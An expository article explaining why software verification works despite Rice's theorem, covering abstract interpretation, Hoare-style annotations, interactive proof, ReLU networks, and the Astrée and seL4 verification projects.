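# How software verification succeeds despite Rice's theorem, and what carries over to neural networks

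## What Rice's theorem forbids and what it permits

Software verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does what it should on every input, not only on the inputs tested. Its best-known limit is Rice's theorem, a result of computability theory from the early 1950s: no algorithm can answer correctly, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. Engineers have nevertheless proved important properties of compilers, operating system kernels and the flight software of airliners. Understanding why these proofs are compatible with the theorem matters for trained neural networks, a newer kind of program that people also want to verify but that nobody wrote by hand.

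Here, a program is a finite text in a general-purpose programming language, one that can express any computation if memory is unlimited. On a given input, it either stops with an output or runs forever. A *semantic property* is a property of the program's behaviour. It depends only on what the program outputs for each input and on which inputs it runs forever. "Returns the square of its input" is a semantic property, but "contains the word *while*" is not, because a programmer can remove the word without changing the behaviour. An algorithm *decides* a property if, given the text of any program, it always stops and correctly answers whether the program has the property.

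### The theorem and its proof

The theorem comes from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation at Syracuse University. The published version, *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953), states it as a corollary about sets of whole numbers. Applied to programs, it means that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

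The usual proof of Rice's theorem starts from the undecidability of the halting problem, an older result that no algorithm can decide, for every program M and input x, whether M stops on x. (Alan Turing proved a close relative of this in 1936; the name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s.) Suppose such an algorithm, H, existed. Then we could write a program G that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. G loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When G runs on its own text, H's output about G is therefore wrong, so H cannot exist.

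Rice's theorem can be proved by a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm D decides a non-trivial semantic property, such as "returns the square of its input". A program that loops forever on every input lacks this property, and some program Q has it. (For a property that the looping program does have, the same argument applies to the opposite property, since a decider for one also decides the other.) Given any program M and input x, we can write a new program T that, on input y, first runs M on x, discards the result, and then runs Q on y. If M halts on x, T behaves exactly as Q does and has the property. If M never halts on x, T loops on every input and lacks the property. D needs only T's text, so its answer settles whether M halts on x without anyone having to run T. D would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so D cannot exist.

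The reduction from the halting problem also works on simple questions. The lecture notes *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) apply it to the question of whether a variable x holds the same value throughout every run, which matters to anyone writing an optimising compiler. The example program sets x to 17, runs M, and then sets x to 18, so x is constant exactly when M never stops.

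Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, proves Rice's theorem without relying on the halting problem. The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers and which no algorithm can decide in general. Brossard takes one program with the property and one without it, and adds the same search for a solution to the start of each. If the equation has a solution, the new programs behave like the originals, so a decider must give them different answers. If it has none, both search forever, so the decider must give them the same answer. Comparing the answers would therefore settle whether the equation has a solution. Brossard checked this argument in the proof assistant Rocq, which verifies every step of a formal proof.

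Undecidability remains even without infinite loops. Rice already showed this for functions that are always defined, and Møller and Schwartzbach prove that no algorithm can decide whether a program may crash, even if the algorithm has to be right only about programs that always stop. A small construction makes this plausible. Given M and x, we can write a program that takes a number n, runs M on x for n steps, and crashes if M has stopped by then. This program stops on every input, and it crashes for some n exactly when M stops on x.

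### The order of the quantifiers

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about all programs. For every algorithm, there is a program on which it gives a wrong answer or none, but there is no program on which every algorithm fails.

Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. We can prove that a program whose only instruction is `print("hello")` stops, because printing one line takes a finite time and no instruction follows it. For a single program and a single yes-or-no question, there is always an algorithm that gives the right answer, since either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" must be correct. Rice wrote in the 1953 paper, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Thirteen years after the 1936 paper, Turing published a proof that a particular routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the correct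 result, as Albarghouthi recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

*Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) includes a lemma showing that if a checker never approves a false claim but misses some true claim about a program Q, a better checker exists. The better checker compares its input with Q and that claim, approves if they match, and otherwise does what the old checker did. So each true claim about a program can be approved by some trustworthy checker, but no checker is best for all programs. The lemma also explains why mechanical proofs must fail on infinitely many programs, as Cousot (2021) remarks in *Abstract interpretation*. If a checker missed only finitely many true claims, adding a finite table of those claims would fix it, which would contradict Rice's theorem.

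But the lemma doesn't help in finding out whether the missing claim is true, which can be very hard even for a short program. One of Møller and Schwartzbach's examples takes a number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Lothar Collatz conjectured in 1937 that this stops for every starting number. By 2020 people had checked every number up to 2<sup>68</sup>, but nobody had a proof. Another example, which has no loop, reads three integers and tests whether their cubes add up to 42. Whether any input passes the test was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, when mathematicians found one after more than a million hours of computing.

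In any reliable system of axioms, it is also impossible to prove that some particular programs run forever, even though they do. Otherwise, one could decide the halting problem by running a program while searching through all proofs for one that it never halts. But which programs lack such a proof depends on the axioms, and there is no general reason to expect one of them in a car's braking system.

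Rice's theorem does not cover questions about the text of a program. Cousot and colleagues give the example of whether a program has at most n lines, which an algorithm can decide by counting. Some questions about running time are also exempt. An algorithm can decide whether a program stops on input 0 within a thousand steps by running it for up to a thousand steps. This is not a semantic property in Rice's sense, because two programs can compute the same function and differ in whether they stop within that limit. The exemption for text is useful because a checker can require a textual feature that guarantees good behaviour, such as a fixed bound on every loop, and reject any program without it. The checker will also reject some good programs, which programmers will then have to rewrite.

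### What a verifier gives up

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do for all inputs in a stated set. A checker tries to prove the claim that a given program meets a given specification. It is *sound* if it never reports a false claim as proved, and *complete* if it proves every true claim of the kind it handles, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that always answers "don't know" is sound. Cousot and colleagues prove a version of Rice's theorem for verifiers. Roughly, a checker that always stops cannot be both sound and complete for non-trivial claims about the behaviour of all programs.

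So something has to go, and Miné (2020), in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course on program analysis, lists the candidates:

- Completeness. The checker runs by itself on any program, but sometimes its answer is "don't know".
- Automation. People supply part of the proof, or all of it, and the machine checks what they supply.
- Generality. The checker accepts only some programs, or works on a simplified model of the program. In a language without recursion, where every loop has a bound fixed before it starts, every program stops and the halting problem disappears. Rocq, for its part, accepts a recursive function only if the recursion has a form that guarantees an end.
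- Soundness. Ordinary testing belongs here, because it covers some of the possible runs and can miss an error in the others.

A small example, adapted from the same lecture, fixes the remaining terms. The program looks for the first non-zero entry in a list t of length n, whose positions are numbered from 0 to n − 1:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    if t[i] != 0: break
    i = i + 1
return t[i]
```

Let the specification be that the program never reads outside the list. Every time execution reaches the line that tests `t[i]`, i is at least 0 and less than n. A statement that is always true at a given point in a program is an *invariant*, and this one proves that the read on that line is safe. After the loop, we can say only that i is at least 0 and at most n. A sound checker therefore warns about the last line, and the warning is correct, because on a list of zeros i reaches n and the program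 reads past the end. Now suppose that the rest of the software only passes in lists with a non-zero entry. Then the bad read cannot happen, but a sound checker that has not proved this will still warn. Such a warning is a *false alarm*, which a checker can produce when it is sound but incomplete.

Some sources swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". The Software Engineering Institute's secure-coding standard calls a tool "complete" if it finds every violation and "sound" if it raises no false alarms, the reverse of the definitions above. Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, traces the confusion to what a tool's output is taken to mean. A sound tool must miss no errors if the absence of warnings means the code has none, but must raise no false alarms if a warning means an error is real. A sound verifier is therefore a complete bug finder. Even Miné's slides describe a sound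 analysis as one with no false positives in one place and no false negatives in another. People who verify neural networks tend to ask for both kinds of reliability at once. For example, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound if it gives only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it finds a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time.

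### ReLU networks

A neural network is a program too, though an odd-looking one. Albarghouthi defines it as a graph of simple operations on real numbers. The type that most verification methods assume, according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), is the ReLU network, short for "rectified linear unit". Its units stand in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer before it by fixed numbers (the weights), adds up the products and one further fixed number (the bias), and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. For a whole layer with input x, weights W and biases b, this is

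$$h = \max(0,\; Wx + b),$$

with the maximum taken entry by entry. The last layer usually leaves out the maximum and outputs the sums as they are.

Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, all biases being zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The network computes the distance between its two inputs. On the input (3, 1), the hidden units give 2 and 0, and the output is 2. On (1, 4), they give 0 and 3, and the output is 3. Numbers pass through the layers once, from front to back, so the computation always stops after a number of steps known in advance from the network's size.

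The example is misleading in one respect, because a person chose the weights. The designer can explain what each hidden unit is for, and can give a prover the useful invariant that the two units are never positive together. In practice the weights come from training. An optimisation procedure starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on many examples, and repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

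Neural networks also often lack a full specification to verify against. Albarghouthi remarks that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in a picture, which is why people use machine learning for the task. They can precisely state narrower properties, for instance that a tiny change to the picture must not change the label. If a trained network has an invariant that would make such a property easy to prove, no designer put it there or wrote it down.

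## Theory of program verification: three ways to get sound answers

A checker for a general-purpose language can stay sound by sometimes answering "don't know", or by leaving some or all of the proof to people. Abstract interpretation, annotation and interactive proof are three well-developed methods that work this way. The following program is small enough to work through with all three.

```
x = 0
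y = 0
while x < 100:
    x = x + 1
    y = y + 1
assert y == 100
```

The claim is that y equals 100 whenever execution reaches the last line. The program has no input, so running it confirms the claim. If the bound were an input n that could be any non-negative whole number, running the program would not be enough. The arguments below, except the interval analysis that comes first, also work for that version, with n in place of 100.

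### Abstract interpretation

In 1973, Radhia Cousot attended a summer school in Marktoberdorf, Bavaria, where Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct by inventing invariants for them. Patrick Cousot (2024) recalls in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* that she had the idea of calculating the invariants instead, starting with intervals. The two developed the idea in Grenoble and published the general theory in 1977.

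Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of the values themselves. The family of descriptions that an analysis may use is its *abstract domain*. In the interval domain, a description gives each variable a lowest and a highest value, either of which may be infinite. Each kind of instruction has a *transfer function*, which turns a description of the states before the instruction into one that covers every possible state after it. The transfer function for `x = x + 1` adds 1 to both bounds of x. The one for the test `x < 100` lowers the upper bound of x to 99 if it was higher, since x is a whole number. Where two paths through the program meet, the analysis joins their descriptions into one that covers both. The result is an *over-approximation*, which includes every state the program can reach and may include some it cannot. If it contains no bad state,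 the program cannot reach one.

The loop is hard to analyze because execution can reach the loop head, the point just before the test, either from the code before the loop or from the end of the loop body. On entry, x and y are 0. One pass through the body makes both of them 1, so joining the two cases gives each the interval 0 to 1. The next pass makes it 0 to 2, and so on. On a loop with no fixed bound, the analysis could go on forever, as the Cousots' early versions did. They fixed this with *widening*, which compares the descriptions from two successive rounds and sets any bound that has moved outward to plus or minus infinity. An infinite bound cannot move again, and the program has finitely many variables, so the analysis must end.

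Here, widening removes both upper bounds and leaves x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. One more pass confirms that this description is stable, meaning that running the loop body from any state that fits it gives another state that fits it. Cousot regards widening as mechanised mathematical induction. Removing the bounds amounts to guessing an induction hypothesis, which the next pass tests.

The guess is too loose for x, but the same extra pass can tighten it. Only states with x ≤ 99 enter the loop body, so x is at most 100 at the end of the body, and the analysis can replace the infinite bound with 100. Repeating such passes could improve a description forever, so analysers use a second operator, *narrowing*, which keeps the description sound and forces the improvement to stop. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) describes an analyser that handles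 every loop by widening and then narrowing.

Narrowing doesn't improve the bound on y, because the program never tests y inside the loop. A pass turns y ≥ 0 into y ≥ 1, and joining this with the entry state gives y ≥ 0 again. The loop ends when its test fails, so x ≥ 100, which together with x ≤ 100 gives x = 100. But the analysis has only y ≥ 0 for y, so it can't prove the assertion and raises a false alarm.

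The analysis fails even without widening. After a hundred rounds of plain joining, both intervals are 0 to 100. This is the tightest correct answer, but the analysis does not stop there. The intervals also include the state x = 50, y = 100, which the program never reaches, and one pass of the loop body from that state gives y = 101, so the upper bound of y keeps rising forever. "x and y are both between 0 and 100" is an invariant, but it is not *inductive*. An inductive invariant holds on entry to the loop and still holds after one pass of the body from any state that satisfies it, including states that never occur. In this program, no pair of intervals for x and y is an inductive invariant with a finite upper bound on y.

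The missing fact is that x and y are equal at the loop head. Intervals cannot express it, because they describe each variable separately. Miné, in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, designed a domain for facts about pairs of variables. Its descriptions consist of constraints of the form

$$\pm x \pm y \le c,$$

where c is a constant. With two variables, these constraints enclose a region with at most eight sides, hence the name. Bounds on a single variable are included, and x − y ≤ 0 together with y − x ≤ 0 means that x = y. The widening drops every constraint whose bound has grown and keeps the others. In our program, the difference x − y goes from 0 to 1 after the first assignment in the body and back to 0 after the second, so at the loop head x − y = 0 survives the widening. The table compares the two analyses, leaving out the octagon's bounds on x + y.

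| Stage of the analysis | Intervals | Octagons |
|---|---|---|
| Loop head, on entry | x = 0, y = 0 | x = 0, y = 0, x − y = 0 |
| Loop head, after one pass and a join | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, x − y = 0 |
| Loop head, after widening | x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 | x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x − y = 0 |
| Loop head, after narrowing | 0 ≤ x ≤ 100, y ≥ 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 100, 0 ≤ y ≤ 100, x − y = 0 |
| After the loop | x = 100, y ≥ 0 | x = 100, y = 100 |

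Octagons therefore prove the assertion without human help. The last two rows rely on combining constraints. For example, adding x ≤ 99 and y − x ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 99. To find all such consequences, Miné adapts a standard shortest-path algorithm, treating the variables as points in a network and the constants as distances between them. But if the analyser also adds these consequences to the old description before each widening, the sequence of descriptions can grow forever, and the analysis may never stop.

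Our loop doesn't need the full octagon domain. Miné's earlier domain, from *A New Numerical Abstract Domain Based on Difference-Bound Matrices*, can express only bounds on single variables and on differences between two variables, which is enough to record x − y = 0. An example from the octagon paper also needs sums. In it, a variable a starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at random, m times. The program then uses a as a position in an array whose positions run from −m to m. If i counts the steps, starting from 1, the octagon analysis finds that a lies between 1 − i and i − 1 at the loop head. At the end i = m + 1, so a lies between −m and m, and the access is safe. The proof doesn't depend on the value of m, but it needs the constraint −a − m ≤ 0, which bounds the sum of a and m.

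More expressive domains need more memory and time. For n variables, an interval analysis needs memory and time proportional to n, while an octagon analysis needs memory proportional to n² and, for most operations, time proportional to n³. The polyhedron domain allows any linear inequality between the variables, and in practice its memory use grows exponentially with n.

### Annotations

A programmer can write the invariant into the program instead of leaving an analyser to infer it. Turing proposed in 1949 that the programmer should make "definite assertions which can be checked individually". Apt and Olderog (2019) note in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* that his proof of a factorial program contained such assertions but no separate invariants for the program's two loops. Robert Floyd's 1967 method required an assertion at some point in every loop of a flowchart. In 1969, Tony Hoare replaced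 flowcharts with rules that follow the text of the program.

Hoare's rules concern statements of the form {P} S {Q}, which means that if P is true before the program S starts, then Q is true if and when S finishes. P is the *precondition* and Q the *postcondition*. The rule for assignment works backwards. To have Q after `x = t`, it is enough to have, before the assignment, the statement that results from writing t in place of x in Q. The rule for loops is

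$$\frac{\{I \wedge B\}\; S\; \{I\}}{\{I\}\ \textbf{while } B \textbf{ do } S\ \{I \wedge \neg B\}}$$

The statement below the line follows from the one above it. Suppose that whenever the invariant I and the loop test B are both true, running the body S once leaves I true. Then if I is true before the loop, I is true and B is false after it.

For our program, let I be "x = y and x ≤ 100". The proof takes three checks.

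- Entry. After the first two lines, x and y are both 0, so I becomes "0 = 0 and 0 ≤ 100", which is true.
- Loop body. After `y = y + 1` we need x = y and x ≤ 100. So before that assignment we need x = y + 1 and x ≤ 100, and before `x = x + 1` we need x + 1 = y + 1 and x + 1 ≤ 100. The first part follows from x = y. The second follows from the loop test, because a whole number below 100 is at most 99.
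- Exit. I gives x ≤ 100, and the failed test gives x ≥ 100. So x = 100, and since y = x, the assertion holds.

The proof needs both halves of the invariant. With only x = y, the exit check gives y ≥ 100, which is too weak, and with only x ≤ 100, it gives nothing about y. The octagon analysis had already produced this same invariant, so an abstract interpreter can supply annotations automatically.

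None of the three checks contains a loop. A tool can generate them from the annotated program and pass them to an automatic solver. Here they involve only addition and comparison of whole numbers, and an algorithm can always correctly decide whether such statements are true. No such algorithm exists once variables are multiplied together, because Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable, is a special case. So even with a correct inductive invariant, the solver may have to return "don't know".

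Hoare's first worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with r starting at x and q at 0:

```
r = x
q = 0
while y <= r:
    r = r - y
    q = q + 1
```

All variables are non-negative whole numbers. The invariant is x = r + y·q, and according to Apt and Olderog, finding it is essential for the proof to succeed. It is easy to find for someone who knows what the program is for, since the equation defines a quotient q with a remainder r. When the loop ends, its test has failed, so r is also less than y.

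If y is 0, the loop in the division program never ends. Hoare's proof is still correct, because the postcondition only has to be true when the program finishes. Proving that a loop stops requires another annotation, a quantity that cannot fall below zero and decreases with every pass. In our program, 100 − x works. In the division program, r decreases with every pass only if y is at least 1, so trying to prove termination would reveal the missing assumption.

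### Interactive proof

In an interactive proof, a person states the claim in a proof assistant such as Rocq and guides the software towards a proof, while a small trusted program checks every step. The proof can use any mathematical argument. For our loop, the obvious one is induction on the number of passes, which shows that after k passes, for k up to 100, both x and y equal k. This is true for k = 0. If it is true for some k below 100, the test succeeds, and the next pass makes both variables k + 1. After 100 passes the test fails, so the loop stops with y = 100. This proves both that the loop terminates and that the assertion holds. The proof of the operating system kernel seL4 is also interactive, but much longer.

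Checking a proof is decidable. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check every entry. A program can also search for a proof by generating all texts in order of length and checking each one. This search eventually finds a proof if one exists and otherwise runs forever, and no algorithm can always tell in advance which will happen. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because a statement of the form "M stops on x" has a proof exactly when it is true. A record of the run proves any true statement of this form, and reliable axioms do not prove false ones.

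Guidance from a person cannot always make up for this, because every reliable system of axioms leaves some true claims about programs without a proof. Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 give an explicit example for any consistent system that covers basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise. Take a program that lists every proof in the system and crashes if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. The program never crashes, because the axioms are consistent, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. People can prove it by adding a stronger axiom, but the extended system has unprovable truths of its own.

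Stephen Cook showed in 1978 that, for simple programs with loops, Hoare's rules can derive every true statement {P} S {Q} if we may use every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom. This result, called *relative completeness*, means that the rules add no incompleteness beyond that of arithmetic. A suitable invariant always exists, because "the program can reach this state at the loop head" is inductive, and arithmetic can express it by encoding whole runs as numbers. But this invariant is useless in practice, because checking that it implies the assertion is the original problem restated in arithmetic. A useful invariant must be strong enough to prove the claim and simple enough for a solver or a person to check.

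Cook's guarantee also depends on the programming language. Apt and Olderog's survey includes Edmund Clarke's result that no Hoare-style proof system can be complete, even in Cook's sense, for a language that combines recursion, global variables, nested procedures and procedures that take other procedures as parameters. Leaving out some of these features restores the guarantee.

### Finding an invariant and checking one

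People in the field have long assumed that finding an invariant is harder than checking one. Cousot and colleagues proved this in a 2018 paper. They trace the distinction to Leibniz, who separated the art of discovery from the art of judgement. They define an *analyser* as an algorithm that takes any program and always returns an assertion about it from a given domain. A *verifier* takes a program and an assertion from that domain, and always answers "true" or "don't know".

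A sound analyser returns only assertions that are true of the program. It is also complete if it always returns the strongest true assertion in its domain. If the assertions in the domain depend only on what programs compute, a sound analyser can be complete only if the domain is trivial, meaning that every assertion in it is true of all programs or of none. With a sound and complete analyser, an assertion in the domain would be true of a program exactly when it followed from the analyser's output. A domain must, by definition, have an algorithm for deciding whether one assertion follows from another. Running the analyser and then this algorithm would therefore decide whether the assertion is true of the program. By Rice's theorem, this is possible only if the assertion is true of all programs or of none.

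The version for verifiers, which the previous section stated roughly, assumes two mild conditions. For every program, the verifier must be able to prove at least one assertion, even one as uninformative as "the output is a number or there is no output". If it can prove an assertion, it must also be able to prove every weaker assertion in the domain.

At the end of our loop, the tightest interval for y is [100, 100]. The analysis returned y ≥ 0, even though the interval domain can represent the tighter answer. Using octagons or unrolling the loop can fix this case, but the theorem rules out a fix that works for all programs.

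Cousot and colleagues then compare analysers with verifiers. We can turn any analyser into an equally powerful verifier by running it and answering "true" if the assertion follows from its output. We can also turn a verifier into an analyser if the domain is finite, by putting every assertion to the verifier and keeping the strongest one it approves. (This requires that the verifier can also prove the conjunction of any two assertions it has proved, if the domain contains that conjunction.) If the domain is infinite, this method doesn't work because there is no end to the assertions we would have to try.

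The paper proves that this obstacle is sometimes impossible to overcome. Its example is a domain with the assertions "stops on input 0 within n steps", for every n, and one empty assertion that is true of all programs. The verifier can check any of the step assertions by running the program for n steps. An analyser of equal power would have to return the smallest correct n for every program that stops on input 0, and the empty assertion for every program that does not. This would solve the halting problem, so no such analyser can exist. The verifier can be perfect because the domain is about running time, which Rice's theorem does not cover.

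As worded, the paper's final theorem covers every infinite domain, but the proof covers only this one, and in some others a verifier can be converted into an analyser. One example is the domain of assertions "has at most n lines", with no empty assertion added. By assumption, the verifier must approve some n for every program, so trying n = 1, 2, 3 and so on always reaches the strongest assertion it can prove. The paper does establish that no general method turns verifiers into analysers, and that for some infinite domains no method is possible.

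The step-counting example also shows why a supplied invariant is valuable. If someone says that a program stops within 4,000 steps, that number limits a search that had no known end. Similarly, a loop invariant replaces a search through infinitely many candidates with three checks that contain no loop. A sound checker will not approve an invariant that fails these checks, so the result does not depend on whether a person, a heuristic or a language model proposed it.

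The theorem concerns the worst case over all programs, so invariants may still be easy to find for the programs people write. The octagon analysis found the invariant for our loop after a single widening. How often automatic analysis succeeds on real software, and how often a person has to step in, are empirical questions.

### What each method asks of the program

Small changes to the loop show what each method depends on. If `y = y + 1` becomes `y = y + 2`, y ends at 200, but octagons cannot prove this because they cannot express y = 2x. Any octagon that contains all the states the loop visits also contains x = 50, y = 101, and from there the loop ends with y = 201. Polyhedra can express y = 2x, and they prove that y ends at 200.

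If we change the line to `y = y + x`, y ends at 5050, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, and polyhedra fail as well. A polyhedron that contains the first state (0, 0) and the last state (100, 5050) also contains the straight line between them, including the state (98, 4949). From that state the loop ends with y = 5148, so the analysis cannot rule out this value. Abstract interpretation therefore needs a domain that fits the program. If no existing domain does, someone has to build one, as Blanchet and colleagues did for the family of control programs on which they developed the analyser Astrée.

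An annotation can handle the same loop without a new domain. Anyone who knows the formula for the sum of the first x whole numbers can supply the invariant y = x(x + 1)/2 and x ≤ 100. The check of the loop body then comes down to the identity

$$\frac{x(x+1)}{2} + (x+1) = \frac{(x+1)(x+2)}{2},$$

which a solver or a schoolchild can confirm. Annotation therefore depends on somebody knowing the invariant. Usually that is the programmer, who chose the variables and had some relation between them in mind.

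Verification can be hard even when no invariant is needed. One example is a loop-free program that reads three positive whole numbers a, b and c, and crashes if a³ + b³ = c³. It never crashes, because the equation has no solution in positive whole numbers. This is the cubic case of Fermat's last theorem, and its proof goes back to Leonhard Euler in the eighteenth century. A general-purpose solver is unlikely to find the proof, but a person who knows it can enter it step by step into a proof assistant.

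The user of a proof assistant therefore needs to know why the program works in enough detail to write the reason down. Nobody has such a reason for the Collatz program of the previous section, and a proof assistant cannot derive one from the numbers that people have checked.

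## Case studies of verified software: what Astrée and seL4 took from people and from the code

Astrée and seL4 show these methods at work on large software that people rely on. Astrée is an abstract interpreter that proved the flight-control software of the Airbus A340 free of run-time errors. seL4 is an operating system kernel, and its developers used an interactive theorem prover to prove that it behaves exactly as specified. Both teams published enough detail to show how much of each proof came from people and which features of the code it relied on.

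### Astrée

The Cousots and their colleagues began work on Astrée in November 2001 at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Their main target was an aircraft control program with 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. They wanted to prove that no run could read outside an array, divide by zero, overflow a number or do anything else that C leaves undefined. These requirements come from the rules of C, so nobody had to specify how the aircraft should fly.

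Like the others in its family, the program sets initial values and then repeats one loop forever. On each pass it reads its inputs, computes new state and output values, writes the outputs and waits for the next clock tick. Control engineers describe the computation in block diagrams, and a tool generates most of the C code from the diagrams.

The programs in the family use only part of C, and Blanchet and colleagues exploited this. The code has no recursion, so the analyser can treat every function call as if it were the function's body. The code never allocates memory while running, so the list of variables is complete before the analysis starts. It uses pointers only to pass variables to functions.

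The team developed the analyser on a program from the family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false and pointed to a weakness in the analyser. On the 132,000-line program, the version they started from raised 1,200 false alarms. To remove them, a researcher picked an alarm and worked backwards through the code to the place where the analysis had lost a necessary fact. If the existing domains could express the fact, the team made a transfer function or a widening more precise. Otherwise they designed a new domain. A lost fact often causes alarms throughout the code that depends on it, so a single repair typically removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms. By 2003, 11 alarms remained, or 3 in some versions of the program.

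One domain the team had from the start deals with counters. If a program adds 1 to a counter whenever an external event occurs, an interval analysis finds no upper limit and warns of an overflow. But these programs count each event at most once per clock tick, so a counter can't exceed the number of ticks. The domain compares every variable with a hidden tick counter. The engineers state how long the system can run without a restart, which limits the number of ticks and therefore the counters.

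The ellipsoid domain required more mathematics. Control software smooths its signals with digital filters. At each tick, one common filter computes a new value from its last two values, X and Y, and an input term t:

$$X' = aX - bY + t, \qquad Y' = X.$$

Let a be 1.5 and b be 0.7, as in a sample filter from École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, and let t stay between −1 and 1. If the analysis knows only that X and Y lie between −M and M, the new value could be as large as 1.5M + 0.7M + 1, which is more than twice M. So no finite interval is stable, and widening removes the bounds. In reality the values stay bounded, because the filter damps its own oscillations. By studying typical examples by hand, the team found an invariant that captures this:

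$$X^2 - aXY + bY^2 \le k.$$

If a² < 4b, the points that satisfy this inequality fill an ellipse. Call the left-hand side Q. With t = 0, inserting the new values into Q gives exactly b times the old Q, so Q shrinks at every step if b is between 0 and 1. The input can add at most t<sub>max</sub>, the largest possible size of t, to the square root of Q. The inequality therefore stays true if

$$\sqrt{b}\,\sqrt{k} + t_{max} \le \sqrt{k}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k \ge \left(\frac{t_{max}}{1-\sqrt{b}}\right)^2.$$

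In the example, k = 37.5 is enough, and X always stays between about −13.8 and 13.8. The abstract domain Astrée actually uses also allows for rounding errors. Once people had found the general form, Astrée could find the particular ellipses by itself, including in code that nobody had inspected.

Another new domain, the decision tree, made up for a habit of the code generator. The following division is safe, because B is false only when X is not zero:

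```
B = (X == 0);
...
if (!B) Y = 1 / X;
```

The generated code often stores the result of a test on a variable X in a true-or-false variable B and uses B much later, whereas a human programmer would probably have tested X directly. An interval analysis loses the connection between B and X. A decision tree preserves it by keeping a separate numerical description for each combination of truth values. The number of combinations doubles with every variable, and the program has thousands of true-or-false variables, so the team had to put them into small groups. Groups of up to 36 made the analysis far too slow, but a limit of three made it fast and precise.

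Octagons also required grouping, because the time needed to analyse them grows with the cube of the number of variables, and for 10,000 variables the cube is a trillion. The team based the groups on the layout of the source text. C programmers enclose blocks of code in curly braces, and Astrée forms one group per block from the variables that occur in simple assignments and tests directly inside it. This gave 2,600 groups with four variables on average, and the cubes of their sizes add up to on the order of 200,000. Only 400 of the groups improved the result, and using those alone cut the running time from 100 to 40 minutes. Larger groups that spanned nested blocks did not make the analysis more precise.

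The grouping works because people and code generators tend to put variables that depend on each other close together in the text. Merging all the blocks into one would make the grouping method useless without changing what the program computes.

The result of the analysis was an invariant for the main loop, which filled a text file of more than 4.5 megabytes. Blanchet and colleagues counted its parts, rounding to the nearest hundred:

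| Kind of fact | Form | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Range of a true-or-false variable | x is 0 or 1 | 6,900 |
| Range of a number | a ≤ x ≤ b | 9,600 |
| Comparison with the clock | bounds on x − clock and x + clock | 25,400 |
| Sum of two variables | a ≤ x + y ≤ b | 19,100 |
| Difference of two variables | a ≤ x − y ≤ b | 19,200 |
| Decision tree | numerical facts for each combination of truth values | 100 |
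| Ellipse | x² − axy + by² ≤ k | 1,900 |

People supplied the forms in the middle column, and the analyzer found about 82,000 facts of those forms. The resulting invariant contains more than 16,000 numerical constants, at most 550 of which appear in the program. Some of the facts may be superfluous, but it is hard to imagine a programmer writing even the necessary ones as annotations.

According to École Normale Supérieure, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the A340's primary flight-control software had no run-time errors, leaving no alarms. The run took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. The team then extended Astrée to the A380's software, and Airbus was using it by the end of 2004, a few months before the A380 first flew.

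The A340 proof ran completely automatically, as École Normale Supérieure says, but only after specialists had spent two years fitting the analyser to such programs. Even a finished analyser may need help with the next program in the family. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, describes the analysis of a control program of about 200,000 lines. The first run raised 467 alarms, and adjusting general settings reduced them to 327. Many came from a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the case they examined, the entries always increase, so the difference is never zero, but the analysis had lost the fact that the two positions were neighbours. The engineers inserted a pair of markers to make Astrée analyse each position separately, and only 11 alarms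 remained. At least one of these was real, because the code stored a constant too large for its variable and the C standard does not specify the result. The engineers eventually removed all the false alarms.

Such hints can't make Astrée approve a false claim, because it checks them. But it relies on what engineers state about the program's surroundings, such as the range of a sensor. Souyris and Delmas point out that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe. For example, a program that moved the rudder the wrong way could pass the same analysis.

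### seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so an error in it can damage everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves as much as possible to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that the C code does only what its specification allows, a property called functional correctness. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes, never reads through an invalid pointer and never enters an infinite loop.

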